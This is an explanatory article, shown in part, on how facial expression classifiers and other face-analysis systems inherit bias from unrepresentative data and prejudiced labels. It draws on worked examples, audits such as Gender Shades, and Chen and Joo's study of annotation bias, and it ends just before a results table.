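# How machine learning systems inherit bias from their training data

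## How a system learns patterns from examples, and how bias is measured

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To sort photographs of faces by expression, a programmer gathers photographs that people have already sorted, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces their sorting. The examples are the training data, and the answer attached to each one is its label. The rule also takes on any flaws in the examples. A hiring tool that Amazon built from past human decisions favoured men. Leaving out the applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020).

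Critics of emotion recognition, which is done mainly from faces, have challenged the photographs used to train it, the labels on those photographs, and the idea that a face reveals an emotion at all. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of 167 studies by Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, describes its use in driver monitoring, pain assessment, classrooms, advertising research and surveillance.

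### Learning from labelled faces

Most software that sorts faces by expression is built with supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) sets out the arithmetic for a simple classifier of this kind. The network is small by current standards, but most current networks still learn from the same kind of loss function.

Each photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with a value for red, green and blue at each, or about 150,000 numbers. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers until it arrives at one score for each category: happy, sad, angry and so on. What the network does to the numbers depends on millions of adjustable values called parameters. They start out random, or carry over from an earlier task. A standard formula then turns the scores $x_i$ into probabilities that add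 up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The loss measures how wrong the answer was. For one photograph it is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave the labelled category. If the label is "happy" and the network gave "happy" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each score shows which way that score should move. It is $p_k - 1$ for the labelled category and $p_k$ for every other one. Suppose a face is labelled "happy" and the network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to happy, 0.3 to neutral and 0.1 to angry. The score for "happy" then has to rise in proportion to 0.4, while "neutral" has to fall in proportion to 0.3 and "angry" in proportion to 0.1. The algorithm passes these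 corrections back through the layers and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Mollahosseini and colleagues averaged over 256 photographs for each step and went through the whole training set 20 times.

After training, the parameters stay fixed. Given a new face, the system predicts the category with the highest probability. Developers check its predictions on a test set of photographs that they kept out of training. These photographs usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they share its peculiarities.

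### Why any predictive feature will do

The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the label, so using any property of the image that helps predict the label will lower the loss, even if that property has nothing to do with smiles or faces.

In an invented example, a training set holds 500 happy and 500 angry faces, and women make up 350 of the happy faces and 150 of the angry ones. A model that uses no information from the image does best by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that detects only whether the face looks like a woman's, and gives "happy" a probability of 0.7 for women and 0.3 for men, has an average loss of 0.61. Training would keep this change because it lowers the loss, even though the model has learned nothing about expression. Once the model also detects mouths and brows, gender adds less, but it can still help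 on ambiguous faces.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label stands for. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately produced one by training a small network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the layout changed, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the location. At least three rules fitted the training images equally well (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on similar images could have distinguished them. Shortcuts also occur in real data. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan,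 and performed reasonably well by combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

When a network could use any of several features, the one it relies on depends partly on how easy it is to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and Fel (2023) built artificial datasets with two features, one a better predictor and the other easier to extract. Linear models showed relatively little tendency to favor the easier feature, but adding a single standard hidden layer was enough to produce one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, though existing accounts agree that networks learn such features easily.

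For faces this has an awkward consequence. In a table of court records, race may be a column that an engineer can at least find. In a photograph, as Dehdashtian, He and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), it is implicit in the pixels, mixed up with everything else the image shows. There is no column to delete. The records of who belongs to which group are also weak, since they mostly give an annotator's impression of the person in the picture and not that person's own account. (An annotator is someone who assigns labels to examples.)

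### Three senses of "bias"

People disagree about biased systems partly because they use the word "bias" in different senses. In statistics, a method is biased if it gives a skewed picture of what it is meant to measure. Dehdashtian and colleagues give the example of an opinion survey that reaches people only at work and so misses the unemployed. A bias of this kind need not harm anyone, as when a collection of photographs has too many indoor scenes.

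Machine learning researchers also use the term inductive bias for the assumptions that a learner brings to the data. Every learner needs some, because examples alone never determine the answer for a new case. These assumptions come from the structure of the network, the choice of training data, the loss and the procedure for adjusting parameters. In the experiment with stars and moons, a convolutional network could not have used location as its rule, because its inductive bias is to apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image.

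In complaints about biased AI, "bias" means a systematic difference in treatment or error between groups that the task does not justify. A group is a set of people who share an attribute such as race, gender or age, as someone recorded or perceived it. Statistical bias can cause this kind of bias, as when a sample leaves a group out, but a perfectly representative sample will also produce it if the labels reflect prejudice. Researchers disagree about which differences a task justifies, and some would not count a difference that accurately reflects the world as bias.

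### Categories and datasets for faces

Facial expression recognition takes its categories from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who held that people everywhere recognise six basic emotions from the face: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Most datasets add "neutral", and some add contempt. Whether faces show emotion this reliably is disputed. Georgiou and colleagues distinguish the expression a person displays from the emotion they feel, and say that facial expression recognition deals only with the expression. This distinction is easy to forget because the categories are named after emotions.

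Ekman and Friesen also devised the Facial Action Coding System, which describes expressions without naming an emotion, using coded movements of facial muscles called action units. Many coders treat raised cheeks (action unit 6) and raised lip corners (action unit 12) together as a sign of happiness. In *RAF-AU Database*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) labelled the same photographs with both action units and perceived emotions to study how movements and judgements relate. Labelling movements requires trained coders, and the large collections mostly rely on judged emotion.

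The older datasets were made in laboratories. *KDEF-PT* (Garrido and Prada, 2017) describes a typical one, the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF). KDEF contains 4,900 photographs of 70 amateur actors, half of them women, all of them white Swedes between 20 and 30. Each actor posed seven expressions from five angles, twice, and was told to show the emotion strongly and clearly. The organisers excluded beards, glasses, earrings and visible make-up. Even so, when Garrido and Prada showed 155 Portuguese students the angry, neutral and happy faces, the students chose the intended label for 89% of the happy faces but only 69% of the angry and 64% of the neutral ones.

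Collecting faces from the web gave researchers larger and more varied datasets, but without this control. To build AffectNet, Mollahosseini and colleagues entered 1,250 search phrases in six languages into three search engines. The phrases combined emotion words with words for gender, age or ethnicity, as in "joyful girl" or "furious young lady". The searches yielded more than a million faces, and twelve annotators at the University of Denver labelled 450,000 of them, with one annotator per image. As a check, two annotators independently labelled 36,000 images, choosing from eleven options that included "none" and "uncertain", and agreed on 60.7%. Of the images with one of the eight expression labels, 146,198 (46%) are labelled happy, compared with 5,264 for disgust and 5,135 for contempt. The researchers suspected that people prefer to publish cheerful pictures of themselves. Searches for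 angry faces returned more than twice as many happy faces as angry ones.

RAF-DB, the other standard web collection, is smaller, with about 30,000 images, but some 40 annotators judged each one independently. Both collections aim to capture spontaneous expressions "in the wild". Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, doubt that they succeed. They drew about 380 images from each and classed 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample as posed. They relied on indirect signs: a smile without raised cheeks, a recognisable actor in a film scene, a plain studio background, or a direct gaze under artificial light. They also sampled each emotion equally, although the emotions are not equally common in the full datasets. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but they are hard to reconcile with a purely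 spontaneous collection.

In results compiled by Georgiou and colleagues, current classifiers reach up to 92.6% accuracy on RAF-DB and 68.4% on AffectNet with seven categories. Nearly all such figures come from testing a model on the same dataset that supplied its training data. One model scored 92.2% on RAF-DB when trained on that dataset, but 76.2% when trained on AffectNet. Systems based on large language models have appeared since 2023, and some still learn from material their developers derived from the labels of existing datasets.

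### Measuring a difference between groups

An audit tests a dataset or system for differences between groups. The usual measures are based on counts, and the choice of denominator matters a good deal. The invented counts below describe a classifier that labels faces as angry or not angry, tested on faces from a large group A and a small group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with the label "angry" | 200 | 40 |
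| of these, predicted angry | 160 | 30 |
| Faces with another label | 800 | 160 |
| of these, predicted angry | 40 | 24 |
| All faces | 1,000 | 200 |

The difference in prediction rates compares how often the classifier labels faces in each group "angry", correctly or not. It does so for 200 of 1,000 faces in group A (20%) and 54 of 200 in group B (27%), a difference of seven percentage points. The base rate, the share of a group that has the property being predicted, is 20% in both groups, so a difference in actual anger cannot explain the gap. If the base rates differed, even a perfect classifier would show a difference in prediction rates, and the measures can then conflict.

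The false positive rate is the share of people without the property who the system wrongly says have it. It is 40 of 800 in group A, or 5%, and 24 of 160 in group B, or 15%. Someone who is not angry is therefore three times as likely to be labeled angry in group B as in group A. Estimates from small groups are uncertain. Group B's rate is based on only 160 faces, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 20%.

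Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. It is 90.5% for both groups together, but 92% for group A and 83% for group B, so the accuracy of the worst-served group is 83%. Auditors report this figure because an overall average can hide low accuracy in a small group. The same can happen with categories of facial expression. One version of the AffectNet classifier scored 72% on a test set skewed toward happy faces, but 54% when Mollahosseini and colleagues evened out the categories.

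Published audits do not always use these measures, and percentages that sound similar can measure different things. Khan and Stinson ran two classifiers on faces from a racially balanced collection and examined a sample of those classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. In that sample, 23.4% of the faces that observers perceived as white were smiling, compared with 33% of those perceived as Black and 37.7% of those perceived as Southeast Asian. These are shares of the negative predictions, whereas a false positive rate is the share of a group's smiling faces that the classifier called negative. That rate cannot be calculated from this sample, because it was drawn with a quota for each predicted emotion. In the invented table, the share of "angry" answers that were wrong is 20% for group A and 44% for group B, while the false positive rates are 5% and 15%.

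False positive rates and accuracy are also calculated as if the labels were correct. If annotators tended to label calm faces in group B as angry, a classifier that reproduced their mistakes would score well on both measures.

### Five views of the source

Researchers explain such gaps in five main ways, and many accept several of these explanations but disagree about which matters most. Some blame unrepresentative data, since a system does worse on people who appear rarely in its training examples or appear mostly with certain labels. Others blame the labels, because annotators bring the prejudices of their society to the faces they judge. Some hold that the learning method adds bias of its own and can link group to label more closely than the training data did. A more radical objection is that faces do not show emotion reliably enough to classify, so better data and training would only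 make systems better at an unsound task. Others argue that a difference in predictions between groups is not bias if the groups really do differ in what the system predicts.

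## The view that unrepresentative data are to blame

Training adjusts a network to reproduce the patterns in its examples, and the loss function does not refer to race or gender. If the trained system makes more mistakes on Black women than on white men, supporters of this view look for the cause in the examples, because the same code trained on different photographs would have made different mistakes. They therefore recommend collecting more representative photographs.

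### Too few faces, or the wrong mix

In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of bias in datasets of faces. Representational bias means that groups make up unequal shares of the whole dataset. Stereotypical bias means that a group is associated with a label, as when women are more common among the faces labelled happy than among the others.

A dataset can have either kind of bias without the other. All the actors in the Swedish laboratory collection KDEF are white, so its representational bias by race is as strong as it could be. But every actor posed all seven expressions, so no group is associated with a particular expression. AffectNet has the opposite problem with gender. It doesn't record gender, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used a second model to estimate it from each face. Women make up 50.5% of the training images, but 59.5%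 of the happy faces and 28.1% of the angry ones. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, found the same pattern in FER+, an older web collection. Women make up 50.1% of its faces, but 61.3% of the happy ones and 36.3% of the angry ones.

Each bias has its own measure. For representational bias, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues borrow the "effective number of species" from ecology:

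$$\text{ENS} = \exp\left(-\sum_g p_g \ln p_g\right)$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the dataset. With two groups, the result is 2 if the groups are equally common, about 1.4 if the split is 90 to 10, and 1 if one group is missing. The measure of stereotypical bias is Cramér's V, which compares the number of faces in each combination of group and label with the number expected if group and label were unrelated. It runs from 0, for no association, to 1. AffectNet scores almost exactly 2 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, so a developer who checked only the overall balance would find nothing wrong.

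Representational bias leaves the network with too few examples of some groups to learn from. A network trained on few older faces, for example, has had little chance to learn how a smile looks on a wrinkled face. A small group also carries little weight in the loss, which is an average over all the examples. Suppose a group supplies 4% of the training faces, and a change to the network would raise accuracy from 90% to 92% for everyone else but cut it from 90% to 60% for this group. Overall accuracy would still rise, to 90.7%. Training works on the loss and not directly on accuracy, but the arithmetic is similar, so training would generally favour the change.

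How much a group loses from being underrepresented depends on how much its faces differ from those of other groups. If men and women smile in much the same way, a network can learn about women's smiles from men's. This may be why Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found mostly small gaps even after removing one gender from the training data, and much larger ones after skewing the gender balance of a single emotion. Under stereotypical bias, the network may have plenty of examples of every group, but group membership helps predict the label, as gender did in the earlier example of 500 happy and 500 angry faces.

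### How race becomes evidence for an emotion

An invented dataset shows how strong this effect can be. It contains 500 happy faces and 500 sad ones. Of the happy faces, 90% are white and 10% are Black, and of the sad faces, 90% are Black and 10% are white. The dataset has no representational bias by race, since it contains 500 white and 500 Black faces, but the Cramér's V between race and label is 0.8. Within each race, 80% of the faces labeled happy smile and 80% of those labeled sad frown, while the rest show the opposite expression.

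What should a model make of a smiling Black face? There are 50 happy Black faces, of which 40 smile. There are also 450 sad Black faces, of which 90 smile. So 130 Black faces in the dataset smile, and only 40 of them are happy. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a label once the evidence is known, puts the same calculation in terms of shares:

$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{Black, smiling}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.04}{0.13} \approx 31\%$$

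For a frowning white face the numbers are reversed, and the probability of "happy" is 69%. In both cases race outweighs expression. The most accurate rule for this dataset therefore ignores the mouth and calls every white face happy and every Black face sad. It is right for 90% of the training faces, whereas a rule based on expression alone would be right for 80%. Among people whose race and emotion are unrelated, the race rule is right only 50% of the time, while the expression rule is still right 80% of the time. A test set from the same source as the training data would hide this failure, because the race rule would score 90% there too.

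The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the shares in the data, so the better the network learns, the closer it comes to 31%.

With a milder skew, the outcome depends on how clear the expression is. Suppose that 70% of happy faces are white and 70% of sad faces are Black. The model now labels a clearly smiling face happy whatever its race, because a clear smile is still right 80% of the time. But it labels a faintly smiling Black face sad, because a faint smile is right only 55% of the time.

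| Probability of "happy" | 90/10 split, clear expression | 70/30 split, clear expression | 70/30 split, faint expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White face, smiling | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| Black face, smiling | 31% | 63% | 34% |
| White face, frowning | 69% | 37% | 66% |
| Black face, frowning | 3% | 10% | 26% |

When the two emotions are equally common, an expression outweighs race only if it predicts the emotion correctly more often than race does. Bias therefore appears first on ambiguous faces. An audit that used only broad grins and deep frowns would find no difference in the 70/30 system's answers, although the same system would label every faint smile on a Black face sad. The system would also be less confident that a clear smile meant happiness on a Black face than on a white one. If the developer set it to answer "happy" only when it was at least 70% sure, white people with clear smiles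 would be labeled happy, but Black people with the same smiles would not.

The skew in AffectNet is large enough to have this effect. If happy and angry faces were equally common in the dataset, a woman's face would be about twice as likely to be happy as angry, judging by gender alone. An angry expression would have to be a correct sign of anger more than 68% of the time to outweigh that. The training images actually contain more than five happy faces for every angry one, which makes ambiguous faces of both genders even more likely to be labelled "happy".

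### LeCun's case for the data

In June 2020, a research model called PULSE set off a public dispute about the source of bias when it turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. PULSE can't recover the lost detail. As an entry in the AI Incident Database explains, it uses a face generator called StyleGAN to invent a new face that looks the same as the input once pixelated. Many different faces meet that condition. VentureBeat reported that PULSE also gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and Asian women white features.

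Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He attributed the generator's bias to its training data, a collection of Flickr portraits of mostly white people. If someone trained exactly the same system on a dataset from Senegal, he wrote, everyone would look African. The online magazine The Gradient collected the exchange that followed.

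Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, objected that the harms of such systems cannot be reduced to bias in datasets. LeCun replied that he had not said data were the only cause, and that his claim concerned this particular system. He listed five causes of social bias in machine learning: the data, the design of the features, the structure of the model, the objective it is trained to meet, and the way people deploy it. He thought data had become the main cause. Several years earlier, engineers had mostly chosen by hand which features of an image a system could use, and those choices brought in bias. Modern networks start from raw pixels and learn their own features. LeCun argued that choosing a simple statistical model or a deep network to process those pixels does not in itself bias the system towards people of one type. He granted that a developer who builds on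 someone else's trained network inherits its biases, but he thought most of those would come from data too.

His remedy was to equalize how often each category of example appears in training, which he said forces a network to attend to the features that matter for all of them. Whether this works depends on which categories are equalized. In the invented dataset, happy and sad faces are already equally common, and so are white and Black faces, yet the best rule is to predict emotion from race. The developer would have to equalize the combinations, with as many happy Black faces as happy white ones, and likewise for sad faces. Race would then not help predict emotion, and a clear smile would indicate an 80% chance of "happy" on any face.

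Several researchers replied to LeCun that the choice of loss can also favour one group, and that systems can strengthen a bias in the data. PULSE's makers agreed with him about their model. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that they traced the problem to a racial imbalance in the training data. When they retrained PULSE on more varied faces, its accuracy on race was between 79% and 90%, which supports LeCun's diagnosis, though some results were still wrong.

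### Gender Shades and the re-test

Two years before that dispute, Gebru co-wrote *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit that provides some of the best evidence that data matter. It tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two collections that researchers used to test face software and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first collection.

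They therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which the researchers divided into "lighter" and "darker". In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%. The error rates for the four subgroups were very uneven:

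| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru tested the South African portraits separately, because the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones and poor photographs might have caused the errors. The South African portraits were of good and even quality and included people of both skin types, and the pattern held. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them and made no other mistakes. Skin colour alone does not explain the errors either, because Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting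 oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. They could not check this, because none of the companies had disclosed what their training data were.

All three companies released new versions within about seven months of learning the results. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. The gap in error rate between the best-served and worst-served subgroups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Accuracy did not fall for lighter-skinned men, and it rose overall. Amazon's service, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

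This is about as strong as evidence from commercial products can be for the view that data are to blame. The gaps were not inherent in the technology, and IBM and Microsoft both cited the importance of training data when they announced their new versions. But the companies published neither the old data nor the new, and they may have changed their training methods at the same time. They may also have tuned their products to the kind of portrait used in the audit. The auditors had not released their photographs, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the re-test. IBM had counted only answers its system gave with at least 99% confidence, which excluded the less certain cases, where bias is most likely to show.

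### Face analysis since then

Success at classifying gender did not extend to all other tasks involving faces. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false positives, in which the software matches two different people, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reports that differences between groups persisted in NIST's latest results, although the leading algorithms had changed. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had followed a mistaken match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias,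 and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

Results have been better for estimating age from a face. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. Gender classification still showed gaps when *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested it on photographs of cricketers. For players from the Global North, the disparity ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++, two of the companies that had done well in the re-test.

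Some of these differences have causes that a larger training set would not necessarily remove. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that false negatives, in which the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, depend strongly on image quality. This is partly a camera problem, since manufacturers have often set cameras to expose lighter skin well. An underexposed picture has already lost information before a model processes it.

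The most detailed recent evidence comes from a test set that Sony's AI researchers built with the consent of the people in it. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and used them to test models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or matching two faces. People who were under 30, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry were more often among the groups the models served best, while people who were over 50, had darker skin or were of African ancestry were more often among those served worst. This is roughly what one would expect if the training data included too few people from the groups served worst, and Xiang and colleagues name under-representation as a likely cause, alongside others specific to a task or a model. The pattern varied between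 models, however. One face detector did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of men of European ancestry.

Because the pictures came with detailed descriptions, the researchers could sometimes trace a gap in performance to a particular feature. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because the models handled grey and white facial hair badly. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and Xiang and colleagues found that this was because these people's hairstyles varied more from one picture to the next. They suggest making such models robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women. Collecting pictures on these terms is also expensive. The pictures for the test set, including those the team rejected,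 cost nearly $308,500, and checking, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000. Training a modern model takes far more images than a test set does.

Someone who blames the data can reply that the hairstyle problem also comes from the data, since a network trained on the same women with many different haircuts would have learned to ignore hairstyles. This is reasonable, but it makes the problem harder to fix. A developer can count the men and women in a dataset and balance their numbers, but hair, beards, lighting and camera settings also have to vary enough within each group, and the developer may not know which of these matters until the system has failed.

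## The view that the labels carry human prejudice

A developer who collects more representative photographs still needs someone to decide which faces are happy and which are angry. Supporters of this view doubt that people judge every group's faces in the same way. If annotators read anger into the faces of one group, a network trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and more photographs will only add examples of the same judgement.

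Researchers who work with tables of loan, hiring or court records have long worried about prejudiced labels. By contrast, Chen and Joo (2021) pointed out in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* that most computer vision researchers assumed annotators' mistakes were random and would cancel out over a large dataset.

### A representative sample with biased answers

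A labelled image dataset combines two distributions. $P(X)$ describes how often each kind of image occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$ describes how often an image of a given kind has a given label. A developer can make $P(X)$ match the world perfectly and still get $P(Y \mid X)$ wrong.

Women are overrepresented among the faces labeled happy in AffectNet. Women may smile more often than men in photographs on the web, or annotators may more readily label a woman's face happy. Only the second would be label bias, which is a systematic difference in the labels given to members of different groups whose relevant features are the same.

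Suppose a dataset contains 100 slightly frowning faces from group A and 100 from group B, all with the same expression. One annotator labels each face, and the annotators label 40 faces from group A and 60 from group B as angry. A network that can recognise the group minimises its loss by giving "angry" a probability of 40% for group A and 60% for group B. If it chooses the more probable label, it classifies every face in group A as "not angry" and every face in group B as "angry". Measured against the labels, it is 60% accurate for both groups, so an audit comparing accuracy would find no difference. Training on a million such faces would only make the network's two percentages more exact.

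Hiring more annotators per face helps with a different problem. Suppose that annotators rate anger on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the average rating of a face from group $g$ by $n$ annotators is

$$\bar{y} = t + b_g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

Here $t$ is the rating the face should get, $b_g$ is the bias towards that group that all the annotators share, and $e_j$ is annotator $j$'s individual error. If individual errors are independent and typically about 2 points, averaging 40 annotators' ratings reduces the random error to about 0.3 points. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias of half a point, but it does make the result look more trustworthy.

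Majority voting can even amplify bias. If 41 people vote on each slightly frowning face, and each votes "angry" with a probability of 40% for group A and 60% for group B, the majority will call about 10% of the faces in group A angry and about 90% of those in group B. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points in individual votes to 80 in the labels. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because annotators differ and faces vary. More votes would help if annotators had different prejudices that offset one another, but a stereotype is by definition shared by many people.

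### Comparing labels with muscle movements

To find label bias in real data, a researcher needs a measure of expression that does not depend on the labels. Chen and Joo used the muscle movements coded as action units. They call the labels unbiased if, among faces with the same action units, the label does not depend on gender:

$$Y \perp Z \mid AU$$

$Y$ is the label, $Z$ is gender, and the symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". For happiness, men and women with the same combination of raised cheeks and raised lip corners should be equally likely to be labeled "happy". Without the condition on action units, a dataset in which women really do smile more would fail the test even if its annotators were unbiased.

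Nobody had coded the muscle movements in most of these photographs, so Chen and Joo used a program called OpenFace to detect them. They first checked it on 24,600 photographs that experts had coded. Its accuracy for raised cheeks was 85.9% for men and 86.0% for women, and for raised lip corners it was 88.7% for men and 88.5% for women. Where a dataset did not record gender, they estimated it with a classifier that was 94.5% accurate.

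They then compared three web collections (AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW) with two laboratory ones (the Swedish KDEF and the Chicago Face Database). The table gives the share of faces labelled happy when the program detected both movements of a smile.

| Collection | Men | Women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% | 8.2 |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | 9.7 |
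| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 6.9 |
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | −6.7 |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | 0.6 |

The gaps in the web collections are far too large to be due to chance, while neither laboratory gap is statistically significant. RAF-DB has the widest gap even though about 40 people annotated each face, as one would expect if the annotators shared a stereotype. In AffectNet, the gap was wider for less complete smiles. When the program detected raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, annotators had labelled 60.8% of the men and 72.5% of the women happy.

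Anger showed the opposite pattern. Among AffectNet faces with a lowered brow, annotators had labelled 28.7% of the men angry, compared with 11.2% of the women. This comparison is weaker, because Chen and Joo define anger by four action units and had too few faces to hold all four constant. A man and a woman who both lower their brows may differ in the rest of the face. The program also detected lowered brows less accurately in men (85.4%) than in women (92.8%), so Chen and Joo set a separate threshold for each gender to even this out. The labels also differed by age: among AffectNet faces with both movements of a smile, annotators had labelled 83.7% of people under 40 happy, compared with 78.4% of older people.

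Chen and Joo think the laboratory collections did better because experts had vetted the pictures. A simpler reason for some of the difference is that the labels in a posed collection like KDEF mostly record an instruction to the actor, not somebody's impression of the face. The laboratory collections are also small, with about 1,000 photographs each, so even a real gap may not reach statistical significance. In the Chicago photographs with raised lip corners alone, 48.7% of the women and 38.3% of the men were labelled happy, but this ten-point difference was not significant.

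A more serious problem is that equal error rates for both genders do not show that the remaining gap comes from the annotators. The gap could also arise because women smile more often than men in the photographs. Suppose that 50% of the women and 35% of the men are smiling, that annotators label every face correctly, and that the program is right about 88% of faces of either gender. Among 1,000 women it detects 440 real smiles and 60 false ones, so 88% of the detected smiles are real. Among 1,000 men it detects 308 real smiles and 78 false ones, so only 80% are real. This eight-point gap is about as large as AffectNet's. In a laboratory collection, where men and women pose the same expressions equally often, the gap would disappear, as Chen and Joo found.

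The annotators may still have been biased. Chen and Joo cite experiments in which people judged women's faces happier than men's even when the smiles had the same intensity, and such experiments do not rely on imperfect software to find the smiles. But the size of the label bias in AffectNet is uncertain, because some of the eight points may come from annotators and some from smiles that the program missed or detected wrongly.

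### From biased labels to a biased model

Chen and Joo next trained a network on ExpW to see whether it would learn the difference. They tested it on the Chicago photographs, after removing the easiest faces and balancing the rest so that 36.3% of both the men and the women were happy. The network classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy, a gap of 5.7 percentage points.

They then altered the training labels. For each combination of the two smile movements, they worked out the average share of faces labelled happy. They relabelled randomly chosen men from "not happy" to "happy", and randomly chosen women the other way, until both genders matched that average. Some of the new labels were certainly wrong, but the errors no longer favoured either gender. A network trained on the new labels classified 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men as happy, and the gap fell to 0.5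 points.

The test shows that a network can learn a link between gender and label from a web collection and apply it to laboratory photographs where the link does not hold. Relabelling alone may not have removed the gap, because Chen and Joo trained the second network on a subset with 3,000 faces for every combination of gender and action units, which balanced the images as well as the labels.

They did not recommend relabelling in practice. It is intrusive, and it could create legal problems for a developer who trains a system on falsified data. Their alternative keeps the labels and changes the loss. Before a network scores the categories, it turns each photograph $X$ into a list of numbers, $f(X)$, and photographs with similar lists tend to get similar scores. Chen and Joo's method pulls together the lists of faces that make the same movements, whatever their gender or label. It takes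 photographs in threes: $X_i$ and $X_j$ show the same action units, and $X_k$ shows different ones. The additional penalty, known as a triplet loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{trp} = \sum_{i,j,k} \max\left(0,\; \lVert f(X_i)-f(X_j)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(X_i)-f(X_k)\rVert^2 + \alpha\right)$$

The vertical bars denote the distance between two lists, and $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose $X_i$ is a smiling man whom an annotator labelled "not happy", $X_j$ is a smiling woman labelled "happy", and $X_k$ is an unsmiling man. If the squared distance from the smiling man is 3 to the smiling woman and 2 to the unsmiling man, and the margin is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5. Training reduces it by moving the two smiling faces closer together or the two men further apart. If the squared distance between the smiling faces falls to 1.5 and the other stays at 2, the penalty is zero. This penalty, multiplied by a number $\lambda$,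 is added to the network's usual loss. With a larger $\lambda$, the network's predictions can depart further from the labels.

Chen and Joo compared their method with four existing ones, many of them designed for unbalanced images rather than biased labels. The table shows the average gap between men and women over five runs, in percentage points. The smaller network also had less training data. The results for anger come from networks trained on AffectNet.

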